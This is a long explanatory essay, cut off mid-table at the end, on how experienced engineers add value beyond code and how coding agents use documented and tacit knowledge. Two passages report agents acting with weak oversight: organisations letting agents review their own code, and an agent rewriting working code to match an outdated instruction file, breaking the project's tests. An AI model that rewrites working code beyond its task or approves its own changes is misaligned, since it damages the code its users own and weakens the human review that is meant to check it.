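# What experienced engineers add to a team beyond code, with or without AI tools

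## What counts as a contribution to a team

A senior software engineer has long experience, usually of one organisation's systems, and colleagues expect them to guide others as well as write code. Much of that guidance never appears as code, such as knowing why a system was built the way it was, answering questions, talking people out of bad designs and teaching newer engineers. Managers have long found this work hard to value. This became a more pressing problem in 2025 and 2026, when coding agents (AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human input) took over a large share of the coding, while a minority of engineers continued to work without them.

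The software consultant Dan North describes an example of such work in *The Worst Programmer I Know*. His team worked for a consultancy at a large bank, and the bank decided to score its programmers individually. The department manager knew that people can easily inflate counts of lines written or bugs found, so he counted finished stories instead. A story is a small piece of work that does something for a user, and teams often give each one points for its size. Programmers put their names against stories in a tracking tool, which made individual scores easy to produce, and Tim Mackinnon's was zero week after week.

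Mackinnon never signed up for a story. He spent his days pairing, in which two programmers sit together and work on one task. With less experienced colleagues, he let them type and guided them with questions, leaving them time to work things out. With senior colleagues, he argued over the problem until they had something better than either would have reached alone. The manager asked North to replace Mackinnon with someone who delivered stories. North refused, explained what Mackinnon did all day, and invited the manager to come and watch. Mackinnon stayed, and North's team quietly dropped the individual scores and tracked the business results of its work as a whole instead.

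Mackinnon never left, so the story can't show how the team would have done without him. North offers a rough comparison, saying that work went faster and came out better when Mackinnon sat in on it. But North gives no figures, he was defending a colleague he admired, and nobody assigned Mackinnon to tasks at random. The story does show that the metric could not register his work. He would have scored zero whether he doubled the team's pace or halved it, and so would a confident adviser who spent his days at other people's desks giving bad advice.

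### Marginal contribution

The missing quantity is Mackinnon's marginal contribution, which is what the team achieved with him minus what it would have achieved without him. It has four parts.

*marginal contribution = own output + change in others' output + losses avoided − time taken from others*

An engineer's own output is whatever they finish alone, including designs and documents as well as code. The change in others' output is the extra or better work colleagues do because of the engineer's help, and bad advice can make it negative. Losses avoided are the outages, rewrites and abandoned projects the engineer prevented. These are the hardest to count because the evidence for them is that nothing went wrong. Time taken from others is the hours colleagues spend in sessions with the engineer, reading the engineer's changes or fixing the engineer's mistakes. The hours the engineer spends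 helping others are not counted separately because they already reduce the engineer's own output.

All four need a common unit. North prefers money "saved, generated, or protected", but days of finished work are enough for an illustration. The numbers below are invented and describe one month for two engineers on the same team, one who mostly pairs and one who mostly writes code.

| Days of finished work (invented) | Mostly pairs | Mostly codes |
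|---|---|---|
| Own output | 2 | 16 |
| Change in others' output | +12 | +1 |
| Losses avoided | +6 | 0 |
| Time taken from others | −5 | −4 |
| **Marginal contribution** | **15** | **13** |

The six days of avoided losses represent a one-in-five chance each month that the pairing engineer stops a design that would have taken 30 days to redo. Counting only their own output puts the second engineer ahead by eight to one, while the full sum puts the first slightly ahead. But if the pairing was worth 8 days to colleagues instead of 12, the first engineer's total falls to 11 and the second comes out ahead. The bank had no figure for the pairing's value to colleagues, which is a reason to distrust the manager's conclusion and not to accept North's without evidence.

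The manager also wanted a replacement, so a positive marginal contribution wasn't enough. It had to be larger than what the next person would contribute. The manager needed to compare 15 with 13, but he was comparing 2 with 16.

The total can also be negative. *10x developers* (2019), an essay by a working programmer, describes well-meaning colleagues who make more mess than three others can clean up. One team, knowing that a transfer was due in four months, gave such a colleague an isolated piece of the system and secretly planned to throw the work away. A person like that may finish plenty of stories, but the damage counts in the fourth term, as time other people lose.

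North would resist this arithmetic. In his *McKinsey Developer Productivity Review*, an open letter criticising an article by the consulting firm McKinsey, he compares measuring one person's contribution to measuring that of one piston in an engine, and says the question makes no sense. He has a point about dividing output into shares. Suppose a release needs both a database specialist and a security specialist, and losing either one stops it. Each then has a marginal contribution equal to the whole release, and the two figures add up to twice what the team produced. If instead two people both know an old payment system, the team could lose either one with little harm, so each has a marginal contribution close to zero, but losing both would be a disaster. Marginal contributions depend on who else is on the team, so nobody can use them to divide its output among its members.

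But we can still say, at least roughly, what would change if a person left. North did so when he told the manager that the whole team was more effective because Mackinnon was in it. He also recommends in his letter asking teammates whom they most want on the team and why, which is one of several ways to estimate the quantity he says makes no sense.

### How software gets made, and what agents changed

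Most software work passes through the same few steps. Engineers first settle what to build and how, and in larger organisations colleagues discuss the plan in a design review. Someone then writes the change on a separate copy of the code and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the shared code. In code review, colleagues or an AI tool read the proposal and approve it, reject it or ask for corrections. Once the change is added, the software goes into operation, and engineers watch for failures and repair them. An engineer who cannot solve a problem passes it to someone who knows more, which is called escalation. In practice the order is looser, and failures in operation often send people back to the design.

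Typing is a modest part of programming. In his letter, North lists many other tasks, including learning the business, weighing possible solutions, meeting legal and security requirements, and guessing which parts will have to change later. He adds that the best developers often solve the same problem with less code, or remove code, and that producing code can be the least useful thing they do. By his account, the bank Goldman Sachs judges junior staff mainly on what they produce and senior staff increasingly on how they influence the people around them.

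Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, distinguish five roles of the pull request. It groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to discuss them, records the reasons for a change, records who proposed and who approved it, and lets outsiders contribute. Nearly all of this leaves a written record with names and dates. Pairing sessions and conversations in which someone drops a bad idea leave almost no record, so a manager who looks for contributions in the records will mostly find pull requests.

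By late 2026 agents were writing a large share of pull requests. According to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026), more than 40% of the September pull requests on GitHub, the biggest code-hosting platform, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Agents opened 110 million that month, about six times the March number. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), which counts only pull requests that carry a public mark of an agent, puts the share at 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages. Both figures are minimums, because engineers who use AI inside a code editor often submit the result under their own names. An engineer whose pull requests carry no mark may therefore still be using AI.

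Coding agents are less common in older projects. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) covers projects with at least 100 recorded changes and 5,000 lines of code. It reports traces of agents, such as configuration files and signed changes, in at least 72% of projects that began after late August 2025 and at least 26% of older ones. The difference matters because the systems senior engineers know best are mostly old. However, the data come from April 2026, and the share in older projects has probably risen since, given what happened on GitHub between March and September. Some long-established companies were already using AI for much of their new code. Google's chief executive said that same month that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the result (EconoTimes,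 *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

Much of the human work went into approving changes, but people do less of this than one might assume. Amplifying sampled 268 agent-written pull requests that projects had accepted in August 2026 or the last days of July. Only 44% had a human reviewer other than the author, even though the sample excluded small personal projects. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. In addition, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey,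 so the bottleneck figure deserves some suspicion, but *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) also reports a review bottleneck, based on activity records from 718 firms that had adopted agents at different times.

A pull request under an engineer's name may now represent a week of their thought or one sentence they typed to an agent. The work that the bank's metric missed is no easier to see, and some of it may be disappearing. A July 2026 LeadDev essay argues that engineers now ask the model instead of the colleague who knew, because the model answers in seconds and they don't feel they are interrupting anyone. If that is right, someone like Mackinnon would have fewer people waiting for him in 2026, and the second term of his sum would shrink. The essay also argues that those conversations spread knowledge and taught juniors how seniors think, and that teams notice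 the loss only afterwards. It gives no measurements to support these claims.

### Three claims about engineers who do not use AI

Engineers who keep away from coding agents are now unusual. In a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, 90% of developers said that they use agents every week, according to Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*. Arguments about the remaining tenth tend to run three claims together:

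1. An engineer who does not use AI tools can be valuable to a team.
2. Such an engineer is as valuable as the same person would be with AI tools.
3. Avoiding AI tools is useful in itself.

The main question is whether an engineer who doesn't use AI tools can be valuable. Making some positive contribution is too low a standard for someone on a salary. The employer could usually hire someone else, and in late 2026 that person would almost certainly use agents. The stronger claim is therefore that some engineers who don't use AI are worth more to their team than a likely replacement who does. Mackinnon's case makes this somewhat plausible but doesn't establish it, because it dates from before coding agents, when a stuck colleague had fewer ways to get help.

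Testing whether an engineer would be worth more with the tools requires a different comparison, of the same engineer with and without them. In the invented example, suppose that the engineer who mostly pairs takes up a coding agent, her own output rises from 2 days a month to 6, and nothing else changes. Her total contribution rises from 15 days a month to 19. She was valuable without AI, but could have been more valuable with it. It would be a mistake to cite the 15 days as proof that she has nothing to gain from the tools, or the 19 as proof that the team could have done without her before.

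The claim that avoiding AI is useful in itself needs still more support. She would have to contribute more in at least one row of the table *because* she does not use AI. For example, she might read code more closely and catch faults that colleagues who rely on agents miss. Even then, her total could be lower than it would be with the tools. An excellent engineer who avoids AI would not support the claim either, since she may have been just as good before AI tools existed.

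## What experienced engineers know that is not written down, and how much of it AI tools can be given

A colleague who gives good advice about a system usually knows things about it that aren't documented. Whether a team can give its coding agents the same knowledge depends partly on whether people couldn't write it down or just didn't bother to.

### Polanyi's claim and Collins's lasers

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian chemist who became a philosopher, made the classic argument that some knowledge is hard or impossible to write down. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but can't explain how they do it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and the term now covers any knowledge that a person uses but hasn't put into words, whether or not they could.

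The programming blogger cekrem concludes that no improvement in language models will ever give them what matters most in a senior engineer, because they learn from text and tacit knowledge is by definition in no text. But this argument relies entirely on the definition, which leaves open how much of what a senior engineer knows is impossible to write down and how much is merely missing from the documents.

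The sociologist Harry Collins separates these cases by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe but haven't, because they keep it secret, find it obvious or don't realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it only by taking part in that society, which is how they learn what sounds right in their native language. In *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, Taber (2013) explains that Collins places this last kind in society itself and regards the individual as a parasite on it.

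Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied scientists who were trying to build a new gas laser that a laboratory in Quebec had already made to work. He visited six of the seven British laboratories attempting it. Those who relied on published articles all failed. One cause, he says in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, was the length of a wire. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, and anyone working from the circuit diagram naturally stood it on the bench. That left a long wire to the top electrode, with too much inductance (opposition to sudden changes in current) for the laser to fire. Scientists who had visited a working laboratory had seen the capacitor in a metal frame close to the electrode, and they could copy the frame without knowing why it mattered.

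Personal contact was essential, but the missing knowledge was relational, because one sentence about the wire would have conveyed it once somebody understood the problem. Collins (2001) describes a later, less clear case, in which a Moscow group measured how long a sapphire crystal rings after a knock. Western laboratories could not match the result until scientists from Glasgow and Moscow had visited each other. Part of the technique was hanging the crystal from a greased silk thread in a way that was too subtle to describe. Collins adds that a visitor can pick up a crucial habit without either side noticing, though such habits often become explicit as a field matures.

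Software work involves plenty of relational knowledge. In one of cekrem's examples, an engineer designed a login system to prevent a particular kind of failure. The documents don't mention the failure, and nobody has seen it since because the design prevents it. Somatic knowledge, such as how to type, hardly matters because engineers seldom consult a colleague for it. Collective knowledge is harder to identify. A team might agree to use the name "User" in code that customers' programs can reach and "Account" everywhere else, but anyone could write that rule down. Knowing when the team would accept an exception is closer to what Collins means, because the answer changes as the team argues about new cases.

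### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known version of this argument about software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding the theory of the program, taking the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person with a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

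His main evidence concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good one. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same programming language, on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's work. Under a contract, group A gave group B the full program text with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

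Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals did not use facilities that the compiler's structure already offered, and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Group B finished its compiler successfully, and other programmers in its organisation later took it over without group A's guidance. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

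Group B had documentation that discussed at length the facilities it overlooked but, as Naur expected, did not see that the text applied to the problem at hand. He argued that a programmer who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is as it is, and can see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought that no set of rules could capture that sense of resemblance, any more than rules could capture how people recognise faces or tunes.

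Naur's second case was a factory monitoring system with about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other document that would help them. Programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, but still ran into problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

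Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. New programmers can acquire the theory only by working closely with people who have it. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", and would rather have a new team discard the code and start again.

The compiler story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Group A was judging changes to its own design, and nobody built the rejected versions to compare them. Hurried maintenance could also explain the ten years of decay. The comparison with faces is less convincing now that computers can recognise faces. They learned from many examples, without anyone stating the rules, so machines may be able to learn other knowledge that people can't state as rules. *Holding A Theory*, a commentary by codepoetics, is more balanced. It describes language models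 as lacking a theory of the program they extend, which leads them to extend it in odd ways, but as extraordinarily good at following the traces that the theory has left in the code.

### What engineers leave unrecorded

Some of what engineers know is missing from the records, including the reasons for decisions, the attempts that failed and who depends on each part of a system. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for 63 past changes to five widely used open-source projects. The study covered the material connected with each change, including the programmer's note on it, pull requests, bug reports, review comments and comments in the code. Two annotators marked every sentence that gave a reason for the change.

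| What the records explained | Changes (of 63) |
|---|---|
| What the change was for | 61 |
| Why it was needed | 34 |
| Alternatives that people considered | 9 |
| Which alternative they chose | 4 |
| Side effects | 2 |
| Evidence that it worked | 2 |
| How mature the change was | 1 |
| Constraints on the solution | 0 |
| Dependencies | 0 |

The figures are low partly because Sun and colleagues left out unusually large changes, and many small ones may have had no alternatives to discuss. Still, almost half of the changes had no recorded explanation of why they were needed. Failed attempts are especially easy to lose because the finished code doesn't include them.

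Dependencies can surprise even the person who built the system. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells the experience of an engineer named Binns, whose software measured silicon wafers in a chip factory. The software collected some data only for its own use. When Binns changed that data, other teams complained because they had been relying on it without telling him. Fixing a bug could also cause trouble if users had already adjusted their own software to compensate for it. An engineer who has dealt with such complaints for years has a good idea of who a change will upset. An agent might also work out who would be affected if it had access to the other teams' code, but not from the component alone.

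Other knowledge is hard to put into words even for someone who wants to share it. cekrem tells of an engineer who spent an afternoon refusing to approve a change that had passed all its tests. He could say only that he didn't believe the code. He had the author explain it line by line, and after about forty minutes the author mentioned assuming that messages would always arrive in order. They did on the programmers' test system, but not always in real operation. An operating manual described this difference, but nobody had opened it for two years.

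The crucial fact was in the manual, so an agent that read the manual alongside the change might have caught the fault sooner, though the blogger thinks AI could never do this work. The engineer contributed a suspicion strong enough to make people look. It's hard to judge how reliable such suspicions are from a story that someone remembers because the suspicion was right.

The remaining unwritten knowledge changes as the group does. Suppose two teams agree over lunch that neither will change a shared customer database until March. Until then, that agreement can matter more than the design documents, and afterward it no longer matters. Engineers keep up with such agreements by being around when people make them, and lose track after a few months on another project.

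### Is it only a matter of cost?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that their fellow economists called knowledge tacit far too readily. They thought most of this knowledge was merely uncodified, meaning that people could write it down but the benefit would not justify the effort. They also noted that a group may work from a shared manual that its members absorbed long ago and no longer open, so a visitor who sees nobody consulting it wrongly concludes that it doesn't exist. They accepted that some knowledge might be impossible to articulate, but thought it of little interest to economics.

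On this view, writing something down makes sense when

*times needed × time saved each time > time to write it + time to keep it current*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that writing down the reason for an odd rounding rule takes an hour, and keeping the explanation current takes another hour a year. If three colleagues need it each year and each saves 20 minutes, the team spends two hours in the first year to save one. Now suppose that agents also change that part of the code 60 times a year, and that without the explanation ten of those changes go wrong and take half an hour each to repair. Avoiding those repairs saves another five hours, so the same two hours of work now save six.

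If the economists are right, teams with agents should write more down, and many do. They usually use a context file, a text file in a code repository that gives coding agents the project's rules and background, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories with such a file. Teams still have to keep these files up to date, though. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed after they were first saved.

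Drawing the knowledge out of people is also slow. According to the blog Commoncog, researchers who study expert decisions often need weeks or months to make one expert's knowledge explicit. *Rasoi* (2026), a study of diagrams that show what coding agents have changed, includes a suggestion for making this easier. The few people who understand a system as a whole could attach the reasons for its structure to a diagram of it, where colleagues and perhaps agents would find them when needed.

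An agent can produce documents with little human effort, but that may not help. *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026) describes one person using AI to inflate a three-line request into forty pages, and the next person using AI to shrink it to five bullet points. Nobody reads the whole document, and the original intention gets lost. People also now do part of their reasoning in private conversations with AI tools, so their colleagues never see those reasons.

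Skilled practice can also be passed on without anyone writing it up. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet. The assistant's developers had trained it on past support conversations, with information about which had gone well. It suggested replies while workers chatted with customers. With the assistant, workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced workers solved about 30% more. The most skilled workers gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

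Weaker workers' wording also became more like that of stronger ones, and workers who had used the assistant did better even when it was out of service. The assistant seems to have passed on some of what the best workers did, although they never had to explain it. This counts against the claim that AI can't learn anything people haven't articulated, since a model can learn from the traces that skilled behaviour leaves in recorded conversations.

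Engineers leave much less of a record of their work than customer support agents do. A support conversation lasts minutes, the company records all of it, and it soon becomes clear whether the customer's problem was solved. It may take years to find out that a design decision was wrong, people discuss much of it aloud, and any one system has few decisions of that size to learn from.

### How agents recover what is in the records

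A coding agent starts an unfamiliar task much as a new colleague would, but faster. It searches the code for relevant names, opens files, follows function calls and runs the tests. If it has the version history, it can trace a puzzling line to the change that introduced it, and from there to the pull request and the bug report. It can use chat logs and meeting notes only if the company connects them. Shaw mentions Unblocked, a tool that pieces together a project's background from fragments of discussion, and points out that the tool needs access to all of those fragments. The agent doesn't have to search for context files, because its software loads them at the start of each session.

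AI is good at finding reasons that somebody recorded. Sun and colleagues built a language-model tool that looks for the purpose of a change, the need for it and the alternatives to it. The tool found 93.2% of the sentences that human annotators had marked, but only 51.4% of what it picked out was correct. The search has to cover more than code comments and notes on changes. Only 3 of the 68 code comments they examined gave any reason, and for 24 of the 34 changes with a recorded need, the need appeared only outside those notes.

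The reasoning behind a system's structure is harder to recover than the structure itself. Shaw reports that several teams at a 2026 software architecture conference used AI to work out the design of systems from their code. They largely succeeded in finding the modules and their connections, but largely failed to find the ideas that had led to that arrangement. She also cites Ford, which was trying to rehire senior engineers after replacing people with AI.

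Agents can also miss rules that are implied by the code but stated nowhere. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. It turns each question and each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers resemble the question's. Another part of the program added the same fixed text around every question before it was converted, so the passages needed that text too. No document or comment mentioned this. The agent's version left the text out and missed another unwritten requirement. It ran without errors but failed every test, and nothing in the agent's reasoning suggested that it suspected a gap.

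To remedy this, Jiang and colleagues built PRAXIS, a system that has the agent practise on existing code. PRAXIS deletes the body of a function and has the agent rewrite it from a description. It then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. After up to three rounds of correction, the agent writes down the rule it had missed. PRAXIS attaches the rule to that function and related ones, and displays it whenever the agent later opens any of them. On a set of specialised programming tasks, this raised the share that GPT-5.5 solved from 16.0% to 42.8%, but the share that Qwen3.6-Plus solved rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

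The researchers' results are less clear-cut than their conclusion that reading code is not enough to recover such knowledge. With a third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the full system raised the success rate from 19.1% to 32.1%. A version that extracted its rules by reading the code, without practice, reached 27.5%, almost two thirds of the improvement. With either version, the agent learns how the existing program behaves. It can discover that passages need the same wrapping as questions, but not why the team chose that wrapping or whether it plans to drop it.

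### Whether context files help

A team that knows why it chose the wrapping can put the reason in a context file. In a study by Gloaguen and colleagues, such files made no clear difference to how often AI agents succeeded. Four agents each tried 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects with the developers' own context file, with an AI-generated one, and with none. Hidden tests decided whether they had succeeded. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, which could easily be chance. The AI-generated files lowered it by 2 points, which could also be chance, and raised costs by 23%. On 300 further tasks from popular projects, AI-generated files again made no clear difference to success and raised costs by 20%.

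These agents used models from around 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about agents in late 2026. But Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude's success rate was 53.3% without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5's was 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment was small, and Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

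Khatri also examined the near misses and blamed them on a lack of skill, reasoning that no fact in a context file would have fixed them. That is debatable. In one near miss, the project's developers wanted the software to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Someone who had worked on the project might well have known which approach its developers preferred.

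Results conflict on whether context files make agents faster. Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), found that agents with a context file finished about 20% sooner on average and produced about 20% less text. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files made agents take more steps. The files' contents may explain some of the difference. In one of Khatri's three projects, the context file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, which is the sort of thing an experienced colleague would tell a newcomer on the first day. Without the file, Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt. With it, Claude ran the set 2.44 times, and the average attempt took about ten minutes less. This comparison covered only five tasks.

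Neither experiment on success rates was a good test of unwritten knowledge. Gloaguen and colleagues had an AI rewrite each task description to specify exactly what the hidden tests required. This made the tasks fair, but it also supplied much of what a colleague would otherwise have to explain. Many of the context files contained project overviews that an agent could put together by itself. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that the agent can't find elsewhere.

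When a file contains something that the code can't show, it can have a large effect. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,625 trials with four models, including GPT-6 Sol. The agents had to add a feature that they could write in either of two acceptable ways, such as storing an identifier as a number or as text. When all the existing code used the option the agents did not prefer, and the instructions told them to follow existing conventions, they used that option in 359 of 360 trials. Nearby code influenced them most. They matched three examples in closely related files 96% of the time, but matched three examples in a different part of the same project only 4% of the time.

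The researchers then tested what happens when a team wants new code to depart from the old. In four real open-source projects, agents with no guidance did the task the new way in none of 120 attempts. With a written rule in the context file, they did so in 117 of 120. The choices were small and far simpler than the design of group A's compiler. But the agents could not have guessed from the code that the team had changed its mind, and a sentence or two from someone who knew was enough to tell them.

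An engineer can write that sentence without an AI tool, so even engineers who never use coding agents can improve the work of their colleagues' agents. They may be slower to notice which sentences the agents need, because they have never watched the agents make mistakes. Colleagues who use agents can report the mistakes, though this takes some of their time.

### When the file and the code disagree

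Because the agents follow written rules, outdated rules cause problems. Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and all the existing code followed another. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Without further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

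Xu and Wu attribute this to training. Developers train models to rank instructions above any text they read while working, so that a malicious web page can't take control of them. The model receives a context file as an instruction, but code only as text it has read. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions that gave existing code priority over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

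That sentence would do harm in the situation that Zhu and colleagues studied, where the file was right and the code was old. The two situations can look identical to an agent, since in both the file disagrees with every example in the code. The agent should follow the code if the team has changed its practice since writing the file, but follow the file if the team has yet to update the code to match. Version history may show which is the case if the dates are clear, but otherwise somebody on the team has to know.

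Late-2026 agents can therefore work out a great deal on their own. They almost always pick up conventions from nearby code, and they can map the structure of a system, find reasons that somebody recorded and, in Claude's case, notice when two sources conflict. They mostly lack information that nobody has put where they can reach it, and a more capable model can only guess at that. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and similar tools. One complained that he can ask a developer why the code is as it is, but the model has no way to ask.

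Some teams have since set up their agents to stop when necessary knowledge is missing, so that a developer can find the person who has it and turn the answer into an instruction. In a follow-up survey of 80 practitioners, 83.5% of those who rated this approach considered it effective, though the respondents build such agents and may be inclined to think well of them. The approach works only if the agent can detect that something is missing. An agent has a reason to stop and ask when a file contradicts the code, but one changing the data in Binns's software would have had no such reason, because nothing available to it would have shown that other teams were using that data.

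## Answering questions from colleagues and other teams

Experienced engineers share much of what they know only when someone asks. Suppose a developer wants to speed up a billing program and finds that it waits eleven seconds before retrying a failed card payment. Neither the code nor the note on the change that introduced the wait, which reads "fix retries", explains why. She would like to cut the wait to one second, but she suspects that someone had a reason for it.

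She has to work out whom to ask. The version history lists two engineers, but the one who wrote the line left the company two years ago, and the other only tidied the file's layout. So she goes to the senior engineer on her own team, who stops what he is doing and listens for five minutes. He doesn't know the answer, but he remembers that the payments team once had trouble with a particular bank, and he knows who dealt with it. She messages that person and turns to another task. Two hours later she learns that the bank blocks a card for ten seconds after each failed attempt, so with a one-second wait every retry would fail.

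The senior engineer gave her only a name. Answering took him five minutes, plus the time to find his place again in his own work, and left no record. Without the name, she might have interrupted three more people, or changed the number and had customers complain.

### Knowing who knows what

The senior engineer was drawing on transactive memory, which is a group's shared sense of who knows what. Psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the term in the 1980s in his work on couples. Each partner remembers certain things and relies on the other for the rest. A group can use far more knowledge this way than any one member has, if people are right about who knows what and can reach the person they need.

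In *Coordinating Expertise in Software Development Teams*, Faraj and Sproull (2000) studied whether members of 69 software teams knew where expertise was, knew where the work needed it, and applied it. Teams that did these things better also performed better. The relationship was strong, and it held even after accounting for how much expertise each team had. Apparently, a team can have the right people and still do badly because their knowledge isn't applied where it's needed.

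The study compared teams at a single point in time, so the causation could run the other way. A project that is going well may leave people more time to find out what their colleagues know. The study also doesn't show how much any one well-connected engineer adds. Less was known about questions that cross sites. Espinosa, Slaughter and colleagues (2007), in *Team Knowledge and Coordination in Geographically Distributed Software Development*, noted that researchers had tested these ideas only on people working in the same place at the same time.

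A coding agent could have found the two names in the version history within seconds, but neither would have helped. With access to the company's chat logs, it might also have found the old trouble with the bank. The senior engineer's advantage was that he was there at the time and could see that an odd billing delay might be related.

### What developers ask

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) watched 17 Microsoft developers in 90-minute sessions to find out what developers need to know during a working day (*Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*). They asked each developer to treat the observer as a newcomer and explain the work aloud. Some of the developers' questions were tiny. For example, one developer shouted across the hall to ask whether B was a valid letter in a license key.

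The researchers sorted the questions into 21 types. In *The Next IDE*, a 2010 talk, Venolia gave figures for 20 of them. Of the 302 times developers used any source, they turned to a coworker 83 times (27%), about twice as often as to the next most common source. Twenty of those 83 cases only concerned what colleagues were doing. But developers turned to a coworker 13 times out of 14 when they wanted to know what a change would affect, and 12 times out of 16 when they were deciding whether a problem was worth fixing.

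Some questions often went unanswered. The table gives the share of searches that developers put off or abandoned, and the longest search of each type.

| What the developer wanted to know | Put off or abandoned | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| Which code had put the program into its current state | 61% | 21 min |
| The reason for writing code a certain way | 44% | 21 min |
| When a failure happens | 41% | 49 min |
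| Which code might be behind something the program did | 36% | 17 min |
| Changes to things their own work relied on | 24% | 9 min |
| How the program ought to behave | 15% | 21 min |
| What colleagues were working on | 14% | 11 min |

Agents can now do much of the work behind questions about causes, but questions about reasons often depend on what coworkers know. Developers found out why code was the way it was in only 5 of 18 searches. They put off or gave up on eight, and five were still going when the session ended. Ko and colleagues explain that in most cases design knowledge existed only in coworkers' heads. Fifteen of the 17 developers put off decisions because they lacked this knowledge, and several got stuck after emailing a question to someone who was away. Two developers had design documents but still went to colleagues when they doubted the documents' accuracy.

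The study is almost twenty years old, covers one company, and observed many of the teams while they were fixing bugs, which probably made questions about failures more common. It also missed some interruptions, because visitors sometimes looked into an office, saw the observer and left without asking anything. More importantly for judging a senior engineer's value, it recorded where developers got their answers but not how useful the answers were.

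### What an answer is worth

A model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000 can be used to estimate this. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) explains the reasoning behind it. An expert can use the same knowledge repeatedly but has limited hours, so a team gets more out of those hours if other people handle routine work and bring the expert only the problems they can't solve.

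*Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) gives the simplest version of the model. Each piece of work contains a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone with knowledge *z* can solve every problem up to difficulty *z*, and so solves a share *z* of them. A solved problem produces one unit of output, and an unsolved one produces nothing. When a worker can't solve a problem, it goes to an expert, who spends a share *h* of the time they would need to work on one of their own, whether or not they know the answer.

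In this example, ten workers have *z* = 0.8, a senior engineer has knowledge of 0.95, and *h* is 0.1. Experts only answer questions in the usual version of the model, but here the senior engineer also does her own work in her remaining time. If nobody asks her anything, the workers produce 8 units and she produces 0.95, for a total of 8.95.

If they do ask, the ten workers bring her two problems on average, which takes a fifth of her time and cuts her own output from 0.95 to 0.76. But with her help, each worker solves every problem up to 0.95. Together they produce 9.5, which raises the team's total to 10.26. A manager who looked only at her own output would see it fall by 20%, even though her help raised the team's output by about 15%.

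Now suppose that an AI tool lifts the workers to 0.9. They need her half as often.

| | Workers at 0.8 | Workers at 0.9 with AI |
|---|---|---|
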